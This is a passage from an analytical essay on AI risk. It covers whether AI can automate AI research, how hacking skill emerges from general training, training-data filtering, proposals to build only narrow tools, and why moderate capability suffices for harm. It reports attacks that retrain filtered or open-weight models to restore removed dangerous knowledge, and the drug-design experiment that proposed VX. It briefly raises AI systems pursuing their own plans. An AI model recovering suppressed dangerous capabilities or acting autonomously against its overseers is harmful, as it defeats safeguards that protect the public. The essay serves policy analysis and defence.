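A sceptic could accept all of this and still doubt that a machine without general intelligence could take over AI research. Much of the work is programming and mathematics, where AI has improved fastest. A computer can check whether a program runs faster or a new training method lowers the loss. But researchers also have to decide which experiments deserve scarce computing time, work out why a result looks strange, and notice when a benchmark has stopped measuring anything useful. Drexler expected people to keep supplying such insights for some time, though he thought automating even narrow searches could greatly speed up the testing of human ideas.

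If coding and mathematics are enough, none of the arguments against general intelligence helps the sceptic. A company could train a specialist in AI research, and the specialist-advantage claim implies that it should. The system Goldfeder and colleagues want to build would learn to outdo humans at any important task, and AI research is an obvious candidate.

If the work also needs wider judgment, the sceptic can make the better argument that skill at checkable tasks may not transfer to open-ended ones. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended tasks. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but they don't assume that it will lead to superintelligence. They think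 the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's abilities.

The chasm fits how developers train models, since an automatic check can score millions of answers cheaply, while questions of judgment often have no agreed answer. It may be less of an obstacle in AI research than in law or politics, because developers can eventually judge a research direction by whether the resulting model is better or worse than the last one. Such feedback is slow and expensive, so good judgment should be harder for AI to learn than programming, but that is no reason to think AI can't learn it.

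More computing power could also matter even if models stopped improving. *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), a summary of Google DeepMind's report *From AGI to ASI* by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, describes a scenario in which a company starts with 1,000 copies of a human-level system and the number grows tenfold each year. After five years there would be 100 million copies, which could think roughly a hundred times faster than people and share what they learn. The report treats such a collection as superintelligent, judged against what tens of thousands of experts could achieve in ten years.

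The arithmetic is right, but research doesn't divide neatly among workers, and identical copies share the same blind spots. The chess game that Yudkowsky cited also suggests that adding workers may not be enough, since thousands of players failed to beat one. He attributed this to how slowly people exchange ideas, and teams of AI agents might do better. The premise that AI will speed up AI research is therefore plausible but has little measured support so far. The no-free-lunch theorems have no bearing on the doubts about it, which concern bottlenecks and judgment.

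### Dangerous abilities as by-products

If a model became good at hacking only when its developer trained it to hack, a careful developer could decide not to. Developers would have this option if the sceptical "contingent" explanation of the general factor were right, and each ability needed its own data and effort.

Claude Mythos Preview is the best-known case against the idea that a general model needs specific training to become good at hacking. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 and restricted access to it, citing a leap in its ability to hack. The company said that it had not explicitly trained the model for this, and that the ability followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Outsiders can't verify this because only Anthropic knows what was in the training data. The explanation is plausible, though, because a programmer who can find and fix a flaw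 already understands most of what an attacker needs to know.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and found that Mythos was a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the existing trend. It was unclear whether Mythos was much better in practice at finding flaws. A seven-month lead is large for one release, but other models would still have reached the same level in under a year if the trend had continued.

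General training doesn't produce every dangerous ability. On the DNA, RNA and protein tasks in *Intern-S1-Pro*, leading general models scored far below a specialist model that had trained on the right data. Chatbots aren't normally trained on anything close to predicting the properties of a gene sequence, whereas hacking is close to programming, which every developer trains its models on heavily.

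Developers can also try to remove a dangerous skill by leaving material out of the training data. Moonshot left out cyberattack material when it trained Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the new model still gained 48 points. It would have gained 57.5 without the removal, which therefore prevented only about a sixth of the improvement.

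The remaining improvement probably came largely from better general programming skill, which would support Anthropic's explanation. But the filter may also have missed some of the material, or Kimi K3, from which Moonshot built the new model, may have learned some of it. The test score also doesn't measure how much removing the material would hinder a real attacker. Moonshot published the model's weights in November, so anyone with enough computing power can now train it on the missing material.

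Filtering seems to work better for biology. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch after removing text about dangerous biology from the training data. The filtered models lacked much of the dangerous knowledge and showed no loss in unrelated abilities. The researchers then attacked the models by training them on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted this attack far better than models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training.

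The two results aren't directly comparable, since one test measured success at hacking tasks and the other mainly measured knowledge. But the difference makes sense, because facts about a particular pathogen appear in a limited set of documents, and a model that hasn't read them can't easily work them out. Hacking is mostly a skill, and a model learns much of it from ordinary code, which nobody could remove from the training data without ruining the model's ability to program.

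The biology result also has limits. Filtered models could still use dangerous information that appeared in their prompt, such as web search results, so filtering protects less when a model has tools. The models were also small, and a much larger one might work out more of the missing information by reasoning. Even so, the experiment shows that a model can be broadly capable and still ignorant of a chosen subject. General training produces dangerous by-products, but developers have some choice about which ones. They have more choice when a dangerous capability depends on rare facts than when it depends on common skills.

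### Would narrow systems be safe?

If general models pick up dangerous abilities unintentionally, one response is to build only specialised tools. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, makes a version of this proposal in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He argues that the danger comes from combining high intelligence, wide generality and the ability to act without supervision. He would prevent companies from building systems that have all three, and encourage them to build powerful tools that lack at least one.

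The proposal has several advantages. AlphaFold can help design medicines, but it can't send an email, rent a computer or deceive the person using it. Testers can also examine a system more thoroughly if it has one kind of input and output than if it accepts any request. Several of the best systems, including those that predict protein structures and hurricane paths, are already narrow, so the world could keep their benefits without building a broader AI.

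It would give up more in medicine, law and programming, where the strongest specialists are usually adapted versions of general models. A rule that allowed these adapted models might still allow broad abilities. MedGemma's medical training, for example, barely lowered its scores on general tests. A model sold for one purpose can keep nearly all of its other abilities, and a determined user may be able to reach them.

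Narrow systems can also be dangerous. *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022) describes an experiment in which Fabio Urbina and colleagues asked a program for designing medicines to look for toxic molecules instead of safe ones. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers made none of them, and turning a design into a weapon takes materials and laboratory skill that the program didn't have. But people can supply what a narrow system lacks. A system that could only break into computers would be just as useful as a general one to a criminal, who would already have a target and a way to sell the stolen data.

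A policy of building only narrow tools would most reduce the risk from a system that pursues its own plan across many kinds of task, because such a plan needs breadth and autonomy. It would do little to stop people from misusing a tool. A narrow system for AI research could also undermine the policy by helping somebody build the general system it was meant to prevent.

### Good enough to do harm

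The best-supported sceptical argument, at least for proteins, weather and chess, is that specialist systems outperform general models. That doesn't make general models safe, because harm doesn't require the best possible performance. Suppose an attack on a water company needs a hacking ability of 60 on some scale. A generalist at 70 and a specialist at 90 can both carry it out. The specialist's lead would matter only if the generalist were below 60, and then the threat would come from the specialist.

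At chess, Gemini 3.1 Pro would lose almost every game to the Leela network but score about 91% against a good club player rated 1800. A criminal with a general model is in a similar position, because most targets have ordinary defences and the criminal can choose among them.

The comparison with specialists matters when defenders have them. If software companies have the best hacking specialists, they can find and repair flaws before a weaker generalist finds them, which raises the ability that an attack requires. Anthropic had this in mind when it gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that they could secure their software before similar models spread. Drexler also suggested that AI security services could constrain later, more powerful agents. This protection depends on who gets the strong systems first and how quickly everyone else installs the repairs. It would be slower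 in biology, because a better model doesn't improve people's immune systems, and vaccines take time to make and distribute.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Better-maintained software, faster vaccine production and closer checks on orders for dangerous materials would all raise the level of ability an attacker needs, whether the attacker uses a generalist or a specialist AI.
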